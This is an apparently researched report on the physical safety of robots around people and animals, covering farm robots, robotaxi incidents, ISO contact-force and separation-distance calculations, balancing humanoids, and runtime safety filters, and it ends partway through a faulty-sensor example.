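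A less obvious effect of using robots is that farm animals have less contact with their carers. Farm animals tend to fear people unless they are used to them. Travers and colleagues point out that animals whose daily care comes from robots may panic when a person has to handle them, which can injure both the handler and the animal. Having fewer people in a barn could therefore reduce accidents during daily work but make accidents during vet visits more severe.

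### What researchers have found about animals and robots

Williams, Sadler and colleagues (2024), in *Human-animal interactions and machine-animal interactions in animals under human care*, use "machine-animal interaction" for animals' interactions with technology, from milking robots to microchip-operated cat flaps. They single out predictability as a factor that research on farm animals' experience of contact with people has tended to neglect. An event can be predictable because it happens at regular times or because a reliable signal comes before it. Robots can presumably be predictable in the same two ways. A feed pusher can come every two hours, for example, or it can sound a warning before it moves. The warning only works if the robot moves after it, because cows learn to ignore a sound that is repeated for no reason.

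Williams and colleagues suggest that machines could spare farm animals some unpredictable handling by people. They also want researchers to develop validated methods, consider the animal's perspective and look for positive experiences as well as the absence of bad ones. These proposals come from a one-day workshop in 2023 with 38 researchers and other stakeholders, all from Europe and mostly from the United Kingdom. They are informed opinions about what to study, and the participants didn't measure how any animal responded to a robot.

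Most of the measurements come from dairy farms. *Occupational Safety and Health with Technological Developments in Livestock Farms* (Hayden, Barim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 papers on livestock technology from 2015 to 2020, of which 64 were about dairy animals and only three about poultry alone. One of the dairy studies compared 118 farms, some with milking robots and some with conventional milking parlours. An observer walked up to cows at the feeding rack and recorded whether they backed away. A smaller share of cows backed away on the farms with robots.

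The researchers attributed the differences to management and the farmer's attitude, and did not find that the robot itself improved or harmed the cows' relationship with people. Farmers choose whether to buy a robot, and those who do may already handle their cows differently, so the differences do not show that robots make cows less afraid of people.

Milking robots also give cows a rough way to express a preference, since in many barns each cow decides when to go to the robot. Most go by themselves, but in two sets of farms that Hayden and colleagues describe, workers had to fetch an average of 8.1% (41 farms) and 14.6% (43 farms) of cows each day. Some of these cows were lame or new to the system, some had teats that the robot had trouble finding, and others stayed away for no identifiable reason. A farmer could treat this figure as an early warning, but it doesn't measure how the willing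 cows feel, because a cow with a full udder may go to a machine she dislikes.

Robots can also fetch cows. In one study, an automated herding system cut working time by 80% compared with fetching by hand, and milk yield rose. Neither result shows whether the cows walked calmly or fled. In a hen house, a prototype robot that collected eggs from the floor picked up 46% of 300 eggs without damage. Its developers concluded that it needed better navigation and obstacle avoidance before it could be sold. The obstacles presumably include hens, but the egg count doesn't show whether the robot avoided them.

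Hayden and colleagues also describe a review by Hostiou and others, which found that automation had removed some pleasant contact with people, such as milking by hand, but not unpleasant contact, such as vaccination, castration and trimming. If that is generally true, cows will increasingly meet people only for painful procedures. This seems the most worrying of these findings, but farmers could easily help by using some of the time saved to walk quietly among the herd.

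### What members of the Australian public would accept

In 2023, Sassano, Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *You’re opening Pandora’s Box*, held 12 online discussion groups with 67 Australians in all. A facilitator described imaginary farms that ran without people, including a poultry farm, and then added complications such as a threat of disease. At the end, participants voted on whether various reasons justified fully automated poultry production:

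| Reason for full automation | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against disease | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Profit, lower labour costs and cheaper meat and eggs | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Animal welfare | 33% | 35% | 32% |

Participants split evenly on welfare because they disagreed about how robots would affect the birds. Some thought robots would treat chickens consistently and spare them human cruelty. One participant, who had worked on farms and seen people shake and kick chickens, said a robot wouldn't "get emotional towards the chicken". Others expected automation to lead to more crowding and more cages.

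In 2025 the research team also ran two community juries, with 12 people in Melbourne and 11 in Mildura, a city in a farming region. The jurors watched presentations by five experts, questioned them, and deliberated the next day without the researchers. Most members of both juries had misgivings about fully automated animal farming.

Travers and colleagues went back through the transcripts of the groups and juries for remarks about the relationship between people and animals. Many participants insisted that someone had to be accountable for what happened to the animals, and that a robot couldn't be. They also valued the "human touch", meaning a farmer's ability, after years of practice, to notice when something is wrong with an animal. When a facilitator suggested that chickens might not care who looked after them, a juror replied, "yes, yes, but we might care". A participant who disagreed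 thought that a chicken might be happiest if it hardly ever met a human, and that robots could be less intimidating.

Travers and colleagues used these discussions to derive conditions that the public might want farms to meet. People should oversee the robots and be accountable for them, and animals should be able to behave naturally and have more good experiences than bad ones. Robots should work alongside people on small or family farms. A feed pusher on a family dairy farm could meet most of these conditions, since the farmer is still there every day.

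Travers and colleagues conclude that Australians would probably reject removing people from all contact with farm animals, but 90 people is a small sample for that conclusion. The project was not designed to study this question, and some participants confused AI software with physical robots. The poll also shows that about two thirds accepted full automation of poultry farms to prevent disease. The evidence shows which reasons people find persuasive more reliably than it shows how many people hold each view.

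### Should harm to an animal count as a safety matter?

A maker could protect animals simply because they are somebody's property. The alternative is to treat their injuries and distress as harm in the sense that safety engineers use for people. The argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. Many animals can suffer, and their suffering matters whether or not anyone owns them.
2. Robots that work near animals will foreseeably hurt or distress some of them.
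3. Makers can prevent a good deal of this at a proportionate cost.
4. Owners' financial interest in their animals doesn't reliably make them do so.
5. Safety rules should require people to prevent foreseeable harm to those who can't protect themselves, if the cost is proportionate.
6. Safety rules should therefore require makers to count harm to animals as harm, and not just as damage to property.

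Most of the Australian participants accepted that animal suffering matters, which Travers and colleagues connect with the philosopher Peter Singer's view that moral decisions should take animals' pain and pleasure into account. A few participants cared only about the price, quality and availability of food. Someone with this view can still object to cruelty, perhaps because it makes people callous, but that is a weak reason to worry about a robot accidentally crushing a hen when no person is involved.

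Robots will almost certainly hurt animals sometimes. Waymo acknowledged that one of its cars had killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023, according to *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* (Guzman, 2023). In 2026 a self-driving Avride car with a person in the driver's seat killed a duck near her nest in Austin, Texas. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a resident who said the car didn't slow down at all. Avride temporarily kept its cars off the roads around a nearby lake, a simple measure that protects ducks without requiring the cars to recognise them.

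A more serious difficulty is that preventing harm to small animals can be expensive or disrupt the robot's work. A sensor that can detect a crawling baby will often detect a dog at no extra cost, but probably not a mouse. A feed pusher that stopped for every sparrow would leave the cows hungry. So the argument supports a duty that becomes weaker as animals get smaller and harder to detect. This isn't very elegant, but any workable rule would probably look similar.

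Leaving animals' protection to their owners works fairly well for dairy cows, because a cow is expensive and her owner sees her every day. It works badly for hens. Suppose a sensor costs €2,000 and would save 200 hens worth €5 each over the robot's lifetime (invented figures). The farmer would lose €1,000 by buying it, and so would have no financial reason to save the hens if they were protected only as property. Stray cats and wild ducks have no owner to object when they are harmed.

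Some engineers may want to rank human injuries above animal injuries so that people don't get less attention, but this isn't a reason to leave animals out of the safety process. Including them would need little change in vocabulary, since the Machinery Regulation's definition of a hazard doesn't specify whose injury or health is meant. Current practice often treats animals separately from safety. *Responsible robotics design* (Eastwood, Dela Rue and colleagues, 2022), a design guide for dairy robots, lists workplace safety under "workplace design and people" and animal care under "sustainability", next to greenhouse gas emissions. A company that divides the work this way might give the two subjects to different teams, and the team that sets the bumper threshold might never learn that the robot could hit a cat.

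It seems right to protect chickens from robots even when the chickens are about to be slaughtered. One of the Australian jurors said that people owe animals a duty of care even when they are killing them. A hen that spends two days with a broken leg suffers in a way that she would not if she were killed quickly.

The argument is convincing if the duty ranks below the protection of people and stays proportionate, but it goes further than the Machinery Regulation. A pet rabbit and a wild rabbit presumably feel much the same when a robot runs over them, so any distinction between domestic and wild animals has to rest on practical grounds, such as how often robots encounter them and whether sensors can detect them.

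### When braking for a dog endangers people

A driverless taxi is doing 50 km/h when a dog runs into the road 15 metres ahead. Another car is following 15 metres behind. If the taxi brakes hard, at 7 m/s², it stops in just under 14 metres and the dog lives. But if the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, that car runs into the back of the taxi at about 33 km/h. If the taxi brakes at only 3 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a collision, but the taxi hits the dog at about 37 km/h. (The calculation ignores the taxi's own reaction time.)

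Ranking people above animals gives a fairly clear answer here. The taxi should brake as hard as it can without seriously risking a rear-end collision, even though in this case the dog will probably die. If the road behind is empty, it should brake hard, because a sudden stop is usually no more than unpleasant for passengers wearing seat belts. A taxi designed to protect only people might not brake even then, since a sudden stop carries some small risk to a passenger and hitting a small dog carries very little. An even less attractive approach would treat the dog as property and compare its price with the cost of repairs.

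Two complications favour braking for an animal. A large animal such as a deer or a cow can come through the windscreen, so braking also protects the passengers. The software also may not reliably distinguish a dog from a crouching child, and if there is a real chance that it is a child, the taxi has to respond as it would to a child.

Robotaxi companies have begun to compete over animal safety. In October 2026 Elon Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting an update meant to help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals in difficult conditions at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*). His remark isn't evidence of how many animals either company's cars kill per mile. Human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, according to The New York Times.

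### The cat under the taxi

In the best-known case, the car was standing still, so there was no dilemma about braking. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car was waiting for passengers on 16th Street in San Francisco, outside the shop where a cat called Kit Kat lived. Witnesses told Mission Local (2025) that the cat sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds and then went underneath. A woman, Meg Brigman, crouched by the front wheel and tried to coax him out, but he moved towards the back of the car. She stepped away, the car pulled out, and a rear wheel ran over him. He died soon afterwards.

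Waymo first stated that the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". A security video that the shop's owner later released shows that the cat had been under the car for about 25 seconds. Waymo said it hadn't mentioned the woman because it didn't want to suggest that she was to blame, but this doesn't explain why its first statement gave the wrong impression about the timing.

Waymo confirmed to The New York Times that its cars have no sensors underneath, and pointed out that human drivers can't see under their cars either. But a driver might have seen the cat go under and remembered it. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that autonomous vehicles lack this "object permanence" and immediately lose track of whatever disappears beneath them. The engineering fix would be to keep a record of anything that goes under the car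 and has not come out.

Brigman peering under the car was another clue that something might be wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting how a passer-by will move, but that this one probably couldn't recognize what her behavior might mean. The car waited until she was out of its path and then drove off. Brigman believes that a human driver would have stopped to ask if everything was all right. Many probably would have, though a tired driver at midnight might not.

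In response to the death, a San Francisco supervisor called for legislation to let local voters decide whether robotaxis may operate, KQED reported. Brigman, who still supports Waymo, wants the cars to have sensors underneath and a way for people outside to communicate with them.

The proportionality argument clearly favours waiting until the cat came out, since this would have delayed the passengers by perhaps a minute and put nobody at risk. Even someone who does not care about cats has a reason to want the problem fixed, because a small child who crawled after Kit Kat could have disappeared from the car's view in the same place.

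## Estimating and limiting the risk of physical contact

Risk assessment is the procedure for finding dangerous situations in advance. For example, cats often crawl under parked cars, and an engineer could have listed that case years before Kit Kat died. Under ISO's general standard on machine design, the engineer sets the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, estimates the risk from each one and evaluates whether that risk is tolerable. If it isn't, the engineer reduces it and repeats the steps.

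### The steps, applied to a warehouse humanoid

The limits of a machine cover what it will do, where, for how long and around whom. The humanoid might lift bins of up to 20 kg in aisles three metres wide, for two shifts a day, among trained order pickers and the occasional visitor. The limits also include foreseeable misuse, such as a picker hanging a jacket over the robot's cameras. Omissions at this stage carry through the whole assessment, so if the engineer leaves out the night cleaner, for example, nobody will estimate the risk to the cleaner.

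The next step is to list the hazards. An arm can crush fingers against a shelf, a bin can slip, a battery can catch fire, and the whole robot can fall over. *Towards Safe Robotic Agricultural Applications* (2023) lists the hazards of a robotic grass mower and traces their causes by asking how each part could fail. The researchers designed for only some of these hazards because the experiments were complex and the robot was at an early stage. That is acceptable for tests in simulation, but a manufacturer would need to justify each hazard it left out.

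The engineer then estimates the severity and likelihood of each injury. Under the European Union's approval criteria, severity includes whether the harm is reversible. The likelihood depends on how often and how long people are exposed, how often something goes wrong while they are there, and whether they could get out of the way. As an invented example, suppose order pickers pass the humanoid 200 times a shift and its arm hits somebody on one pass in 10,000, which averages one blow every 50 shifts. Nobody has such figures for a new robot, so engineers usually sort severity and likelihood into rough classes, and two competent engineers may well put the same injury in different classes.

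Whether one blow every 50 shifts is tolerable depends on how severe the blow is and what it would take to prevent it. British law requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". According to *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014), a company must show objectively that it could not have foreseen the harm, that further measures were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm was outside its responsibility.

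Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to design the hazard out, for example by storing heavy bins at waist height so that the humanoid never lifts one above a person's head. They then add protection against the remaining hazards, such as sensors that stop the arm. Only after that do they rely on warnings, training and instructions. A bin at waist height can't fall on anybody's head, even if the sensors fail and the picker isn't paying attention. A sensor protects people only if it works, and a warning helps only if someone notices it, understands it and has time to act. A manufacturer therefore can't substitute a warning label for a guard that it could have fitted.

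The steps repeat because each measure can create new hazards. A humanoid that sits down whenever somebody comes near is less likely to fall on them, but a person carrying a large box may trip over it.

### Hazards outside the task

Engineers commonly look for hazards by going through a robot's task and asking what could go wrong at each step. This works for a welding arm behind a fence, which encounters little outside its task. Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that it works badly for mobile robots, which may spend most of their time dealing with things unrelated to their task. They call these encounters "non-mission interactions". For example, a household robot bringing a drink to the sofa may encounter a sleeping dog, a wet floor, a candle and a visitor's child, and engineers who consider only the steps of delivering a drink could miss these hazards.

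Dogramadzi and colleagues found this gap in published analyses. The RobuWalker helps people stand up and walk, and drives across the room by itself when its user calls it, but the published results of its analysis included no hazards from unrelated things in the room. An analysis of a therapeutic robot for disabled children examined how child and robot would interact, but nothing outside the planned tasks. A likely reason is that researchers tested personal robots in mock homes, after removing most of the hazards of a real one.

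Dogramadzi and colleagues propose an environmental survey, which starts from the robot's surroundings instead of its task. Analysts consider what the robot might meet there and use a set of prompt words to ask how each encounter could go wrong. The team tried the method in several small trials in Bristol in 2011 and 2012. Such trials can show that the method is usable, but not that it finds every hazard. The researchers accept that nobody can formally guarantee a complete list, because a robot's working life and surroundings have no fixed bounds.

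Robots can also do harm through objects. Ertle uses the term "object interaction hazards" for dangers that arise when something a robot picks up, carries or puts down interacts with something nearby. A plastic bowl is harmless on a table but may start a fire if a robot puts it on a hot hob. Similarly, a humanoid can knock a tin of paint onto a picker's foot by brushing against a shelf, even if the contact is too light for a person to feel. In 2013 Ertle found that neither researchers nor the relevant standards had addressed this type of hazard. Limits on speed and force don't help much, since the robot can start the fire even if it puts the bowl down slowly and gently. To prevent the fire, it would have to recognise the bowl and the hob and predict what happens when they touch.

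### Keeping a safe distance

Engineers have more exact methods for contact between a robot and a human body. In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the four ways of working that the specification describes. The robot can hold still while a person is in its workspace, let a person guide it by hand, keep its distance from people, or limit the force of any contact.

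ISO has since brought this material into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions. The formula for distance is now in a mandatory annex, while the force limits are in an informative one, so a designer has somewhat more freedom to depart from those limits.

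Separation monitoring keeps a robot far enough from people that it can stop before someone walking towards it arrives. The required distance is

*S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + dₛ + C + Z*

where *vₕ* and *vᵣ* are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, *tᵣ* is the robot's reaction time, *tₛ* its stopping time and *dₛ* its stopping distance. *C* is the intrusion allowance, which covers how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds. *Z* covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

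Take a person walking briskly at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | given | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | given | 0.20 |
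| Measurement uncertainties | given | 0.10 |
| Required distance | sum | 1.19 |

The person covers more than half of the distance by continuing to walk while the robot brakes. Each tenth of a second that slow sensing adds to the reaction time increases the distance by 26 centimetres.

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) rearranges the formula to give the highest speed at which a robot may approach someone at a given distance. If the robot in the example always took 0.3 seconds to stop, it would have to slow to 0.4 m/s when the person was 1.04 metres away and stand still at 0.94 metres. Enforcing these limits requires a monitor that can stop the robot even when its main program fails.

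The required distance also depends on how fast the person is moving. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.20 metres while the robot reacted and stopped, so the required distance would be 1.75 metres. A robot set for 1.19 metres would probably still be moving when the child reached it. For some robots, any such distance is impractical. A feed pusher that had to stay more than a metre away from every cow could not push feed within their reach.

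### Limiting the force of a contact

The alternative is to let the robot touch people but restrict its speed so that the force stays below a limit for the body part it hits. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the permitted speed from a simple collision model. A mass *mᵣ* represents the part of the robot that contributes to the impact, a mass *mₕ* represents the body part, and a spring of stiffness *k* between them represents the soft tissue.

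The robot arrives at speed *v* and compresses the spring until both masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that common speed. The kinetic energy lost on the way has gone into the tissue, and it equals

*E = ½μv²*, where *μ = mₕmᵣ / (mₕ + mᵣ)*

The quantity *μ* is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. If 3 kg of robot hits 1 kg of body at 1 m/s, for example, both end up moving at 0.75 m/s, and 0.375 of the original 1.5 joules goes into the tissue. A spring compressed with a force *F* stores an energy of *F²/(2k)*. Setting the two energies equal gives the permitted speed:

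*v = F / √(μk)*

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates the permitted robot speed for a blow to the chest, using values from ISO/TS 15066. The chest has a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, and an effective mass of 40 kg. The pressure limit for a brief impact is 240 N/cm², so the force limit for a contact area of 1 cm² is 240 N. The robot is an arm with 23.9 kg of moving parts and no load, so its effective mass is half that, 11.95 kg. The reduced mass of the chest and arm is then 9.2 kg, and the permitted speed is 240 / √(9.2 × 25,000) = 0.50 m/s.

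The researchers chose a slightly lower speed, 0.42 m/s, and combined the two methods. When a person comes within 0.73 metres, the arm slows to a speed at which contact is acceptable, so it can keep working.

The permitted speed depends heavily on the contact area. An edge that touches only a quarter of a square centimetre would reduce it to about 0.13 m/s. A slow, rounded arm can therefore become dangerous when it picks up a screwdriver. Zanella and colleagues point out that under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, only an application can count as collaborative, not a robot by itself.

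For the same contact, the permitted speed falls as the robot gets heavier, but it stays above about 0.24 m/s because the reduced mass cannot exceed the 40 kg of the chest. The 635 kg Juno, at 0.2 m/s, would be just within the limit. Its successor, at 1.2 m/s, would be moving at almost five times the limit if it hit somebody before braking. This comparison is rough, since neither machine is an industrial robot and a broad bumper would spread the force.

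The model also ignores walls and other obstacles behind the person. A person with free space behind them moves back when the robot hits, which limits the force, but someone trapped against a shelf can't, and the robot may keep pressing. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports collision measurements with two models of robot arm, using limits of 280 N for the first half second and 140 N after that. For clamping, the calculation in ISO/TS 15066 allowed only 0.13 m/s, but 0.45 m/s was possible with a soft skin that triggered an emergency stop on contact. The calculation can therefore be much too cautious for a well-padded robot, and a maker who measures the forces may be able to run the robot much faster.

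### Whose pain set the limits

The force and pressure limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Pain usually begins well before injury, so a limit based on its onset leaves some margin.

The tests on volunteers in Mainz applied pressure slowly, but a collision starts with a brief impact. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the limit for slow contact when contact lasts less than half a second, because tissue tolerates short loads better. Other experiments support this factor, but the Mainz tests did not examine it. ISO kept the same limits in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

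Healthy adults are a reasonable stand-in for factory workers but a poor one for the people in a home, who may include babies and older people with brittle bones. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard for industrial robots excludes consumer products for domestic use and service robots that interact with the public. A manufacturer that applies the standard's limits to a household robot is therefore using them outside the setting they were written for.

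Substituting a child's weight isn't enough to adapt the formula to children. If a toddler's whole 10 kg replaces the 40 kg used for an adult's chest and everything else stays the same, the reduced mass falls to 5.4 kg and the permitted speed rises from 0.50 to 0.65 m/s. The speed rises because a lighter body gives way more easily, so its tissue absorbs less energy at a given speed. But the toddler would move off at about 0.35 m/s, three times as fast as the adult would, and probably fall over, which the formula doesn't cover. A child's force limit and tissue stiffness presumably differ from an adult's too. Until suitable data are available, it seems wise to design household robots to avoid moving contact with small children altogether.

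Contact limits for animals are hard to set, first because their pain is hard to measure. A human volunteer can say when pressure becomes painful, but a cow may pull her leg away because she is startled, or tolerate pain because she is hungry. Limits for human shins also can't simply be applied to a hoof, an udder or a cat's ribs. The physical model should still work for animals, since momentum and energy don't depend on species, but it lacks reliable values of *F*, *k* and *mₕ* for each animal and body part. Farm robots could be a good place to start collecting these values, because the animals are large, encounters are frequent and a vet is often available.

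### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

Both methods rely on the robot becoming harmless once it stops, but a balancing humanoid can fall when its motors stop, because they keep it upright. The American company Agility Robotics makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit. The newest model, Digit 5, weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and stands nearly six feet (1.8 metres) tall, according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026).

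Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor. If the robot loses power and topples, it releases roughly 1,100 joules, about a thousand times the 1.15 joules that corresponds to the chest limit in the worked case. Folding knees would absorb some of the energy, and only part of the rest would go into any one person, but even a small part would far exceed the limit. A rigid body 1.8 metres tall can also reach up to 1.8 metres from its feet when it falls, well beyond the 1.19 metres in the separation example.

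Engineers therefore use a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the machine has stopped moving, then cuts the power. Agility built one into an earlier Digit, and Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that pressing the emergency stop button lets that robot halt gently without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* also lists a separate safety controller. The stop helps when a person presses the button in time, but it can't help if the fault is in the battery, a leg motor or the balance software, since the robot needs all of these to stop in a controlled way.

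Sitting is a better safe state because a seated robot has less height to fall from and may not need power to stay in place, but the robot has to sit down before it gains these benefits.

### What Digit 5 does when a person approaches

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without the barriers earlier Digits needed. The company says the robot uses AI and several types of sensor to watch for people. It responds to them by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the press release quoted in Gizmodo's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026). Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. The robot also signals with lights and sounds when it is about to move.

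*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops down when a person comes round a corner. Corners are a hard case for this strategy. If sitting down took two seconds (an invented figure) and the robot had to finish before the person arrived, the required distance in the earlier example would grow from 1.19 to 3.91 metres. A person who steps out from behind a shelf is often much closer than that.

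Sensors outside the robot, such as a camera above the corner, could give it the seconds it needs. In October 2026 Agility announced that it was working with FORT Robotics on a pendant with which a supervisor can stop the robot and on systems that extend its detection of people beyond its own sensors. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) presents this as an extra layer of protection for whole fleets.

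Agility describes its Digit 5 robot as "cooperatively safe". Tech Briefs contrasts this with collaborative safety, under which a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time. So Agility is mainly claiming that Digit 5 avoids contact with people, not that its touch is harmless.

All of these are the company's own statements about a robot that it plans to supply to its first customers in mid-2027. Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation by earlier models. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that those models had to stay behind barriers. The hours are therefore some evidence of how reliably Digit walks and lifts, but very little evidence of how it behaves when a picker steps in front of it. The same article describes legged humanoids as less predictable than wheeled machines and riskier near people.

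### Draft standards for robots that balance

No published ISO standard yet covers this kind of robot in a warehouse. According to ISO's proposal for a new one, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply to industry. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology.

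The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover legged and wheeled industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early version that member bodies comment on. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That timeline would end in mid-2028, about a year after the first Digit 5 deliveries.

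The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover humanoids in shops or homes. A second part, on how to integrate such robots into a particular workplace, is still to come. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that the European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Makers of walking robots will have to meet its requirements without a dedicated standard to follow.

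China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend that a robot approach people at no more than 0.5 m/s, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A single speed limit is easy to test but doesn't account for the robot's mass. If a robot as heavy as Digit 5 hit a person's chest at that speed, with its whole mass behind a contact area of one square centimetre, the force would be about 440 N by the force formula. The robot would have to slow to 0.27 m/s to meet the limit of 240 N.

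On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry also announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that a planned companion standard on ethics would require a robot to get its user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The force limits do not address consent, because a painless touch can still be unwelcome.

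## Independent monitors that stop or correct a robot

A speed limit doesn't protect anyone if the software meant to enforce it is faulty. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a robot in operation and stops or corrects it, such as the backup system behind the bumper of Lely's Vector.

Monitors are most useful when engineers can't verify the main controller. A humanoid that chooses its movements with a learned model has far too many possible behaviours for anyone to check, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems of this kind as still out of reach. A monitor that only checks whether the robot can still stop in time is much simpler, so engineers can prove properties of the monitor and leave the controller unverified. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement under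 the name Simplex, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote.

The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this case to introduce the method in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. They point out that a monitor doesn't get harder to verify as the main controller gets more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when they update the controller. But they warn that a monitor doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

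### From reading the state to changing the command

Many times a second, a monitor reads the robot's state, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and the command that the controller is about to send to the motors. It then tests a condition, such as whether the robot could still stop before reaching the obstacle. If the condition holds, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. If not, it modifies the command or replaces it with one from a simple backup controller, which usually stops the robot.

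The condition has to rule out any state from which the robot can no longer avoid harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet (0.6 metres) from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Replacing the robot's command with one from a backup controller is simple but abrupt, and it works only from states in which engineers have shown that the backup controller can recover. Modifying the command is gentler but takes more computation. Specialists disagree about which method is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues associate rapid flickering between commands with switching to a backup controller, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a drawback of filters, which modify commands. Smoothness probably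 depends on how well engineers build either one.

Designers must also decide when the main controller can resume control. After a forced stop, the Vector waits for a person to clear the alarm. A monitor that returns control as soon as its condition is met again saves time, but the robot may repeatedly lurch forward and stop in front of a cow that hasn't moved.

### A safety filter in one dimension

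A safety filter is a monitor that makes the smallest correction needed to keep the robot safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the usual mathematics. The engineer chooses a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too. If the condition always holds, then

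*h(t) ≥ h(0) · exp(−αt)*

and the right-hand side never becomes negative, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. If some available command always satisfies the condition, *h* is a control barrier function. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller asked for.

Suppose a household robot rolls at *v* = 1 m/s towards a sleeping dog at distance *d*, and can brake at up to 1 m/s². It needs *v²/2*, or half a metre, to stop. A suitable function is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

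*h = d − v²/2*

The distance shrinks at speed *v*, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration *u*, so *dh/dt = −v(1 + u)*. Full braking (*u* = −1) makes this zero, which means that the robot can always comply. With *α* set to 1 per second and the robot moving at 1 m/s, the condition reduces to *u ≤ h − 1*:

| Distance to the dog (m) | *h* (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | What the robot may do |
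|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | Speed up a little |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | Hold its speed |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Brake at half strength or harder |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | Brake fully |

A robot commanded to keep moving at 1 m/s therefore starts slowing down at 1.5 metres. It approaches the dog more and more slowly and in theory never touches it, though a sensible designer would add a margin.

The constant *α* determines how early the filter steps in, as *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains for a closely related form of the condition. With *α* at 5 per second, the robot would hold its speed until it was 0.7 metres away and then brake much harder. Both settings are safe in theory, but the dog would probably be more comfortable with the earlier, gentler braking.

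### The same robot with a faulty sensor

If the sensor overestimates every distance by 40 centimetres, it reads 0.9 metres when the dog is 0.5 metres away and the robot should be braking fully. The filter then calculates an *h* of 0.4 and, at 1 m/s, would accept braking at only 0.6 m/s².

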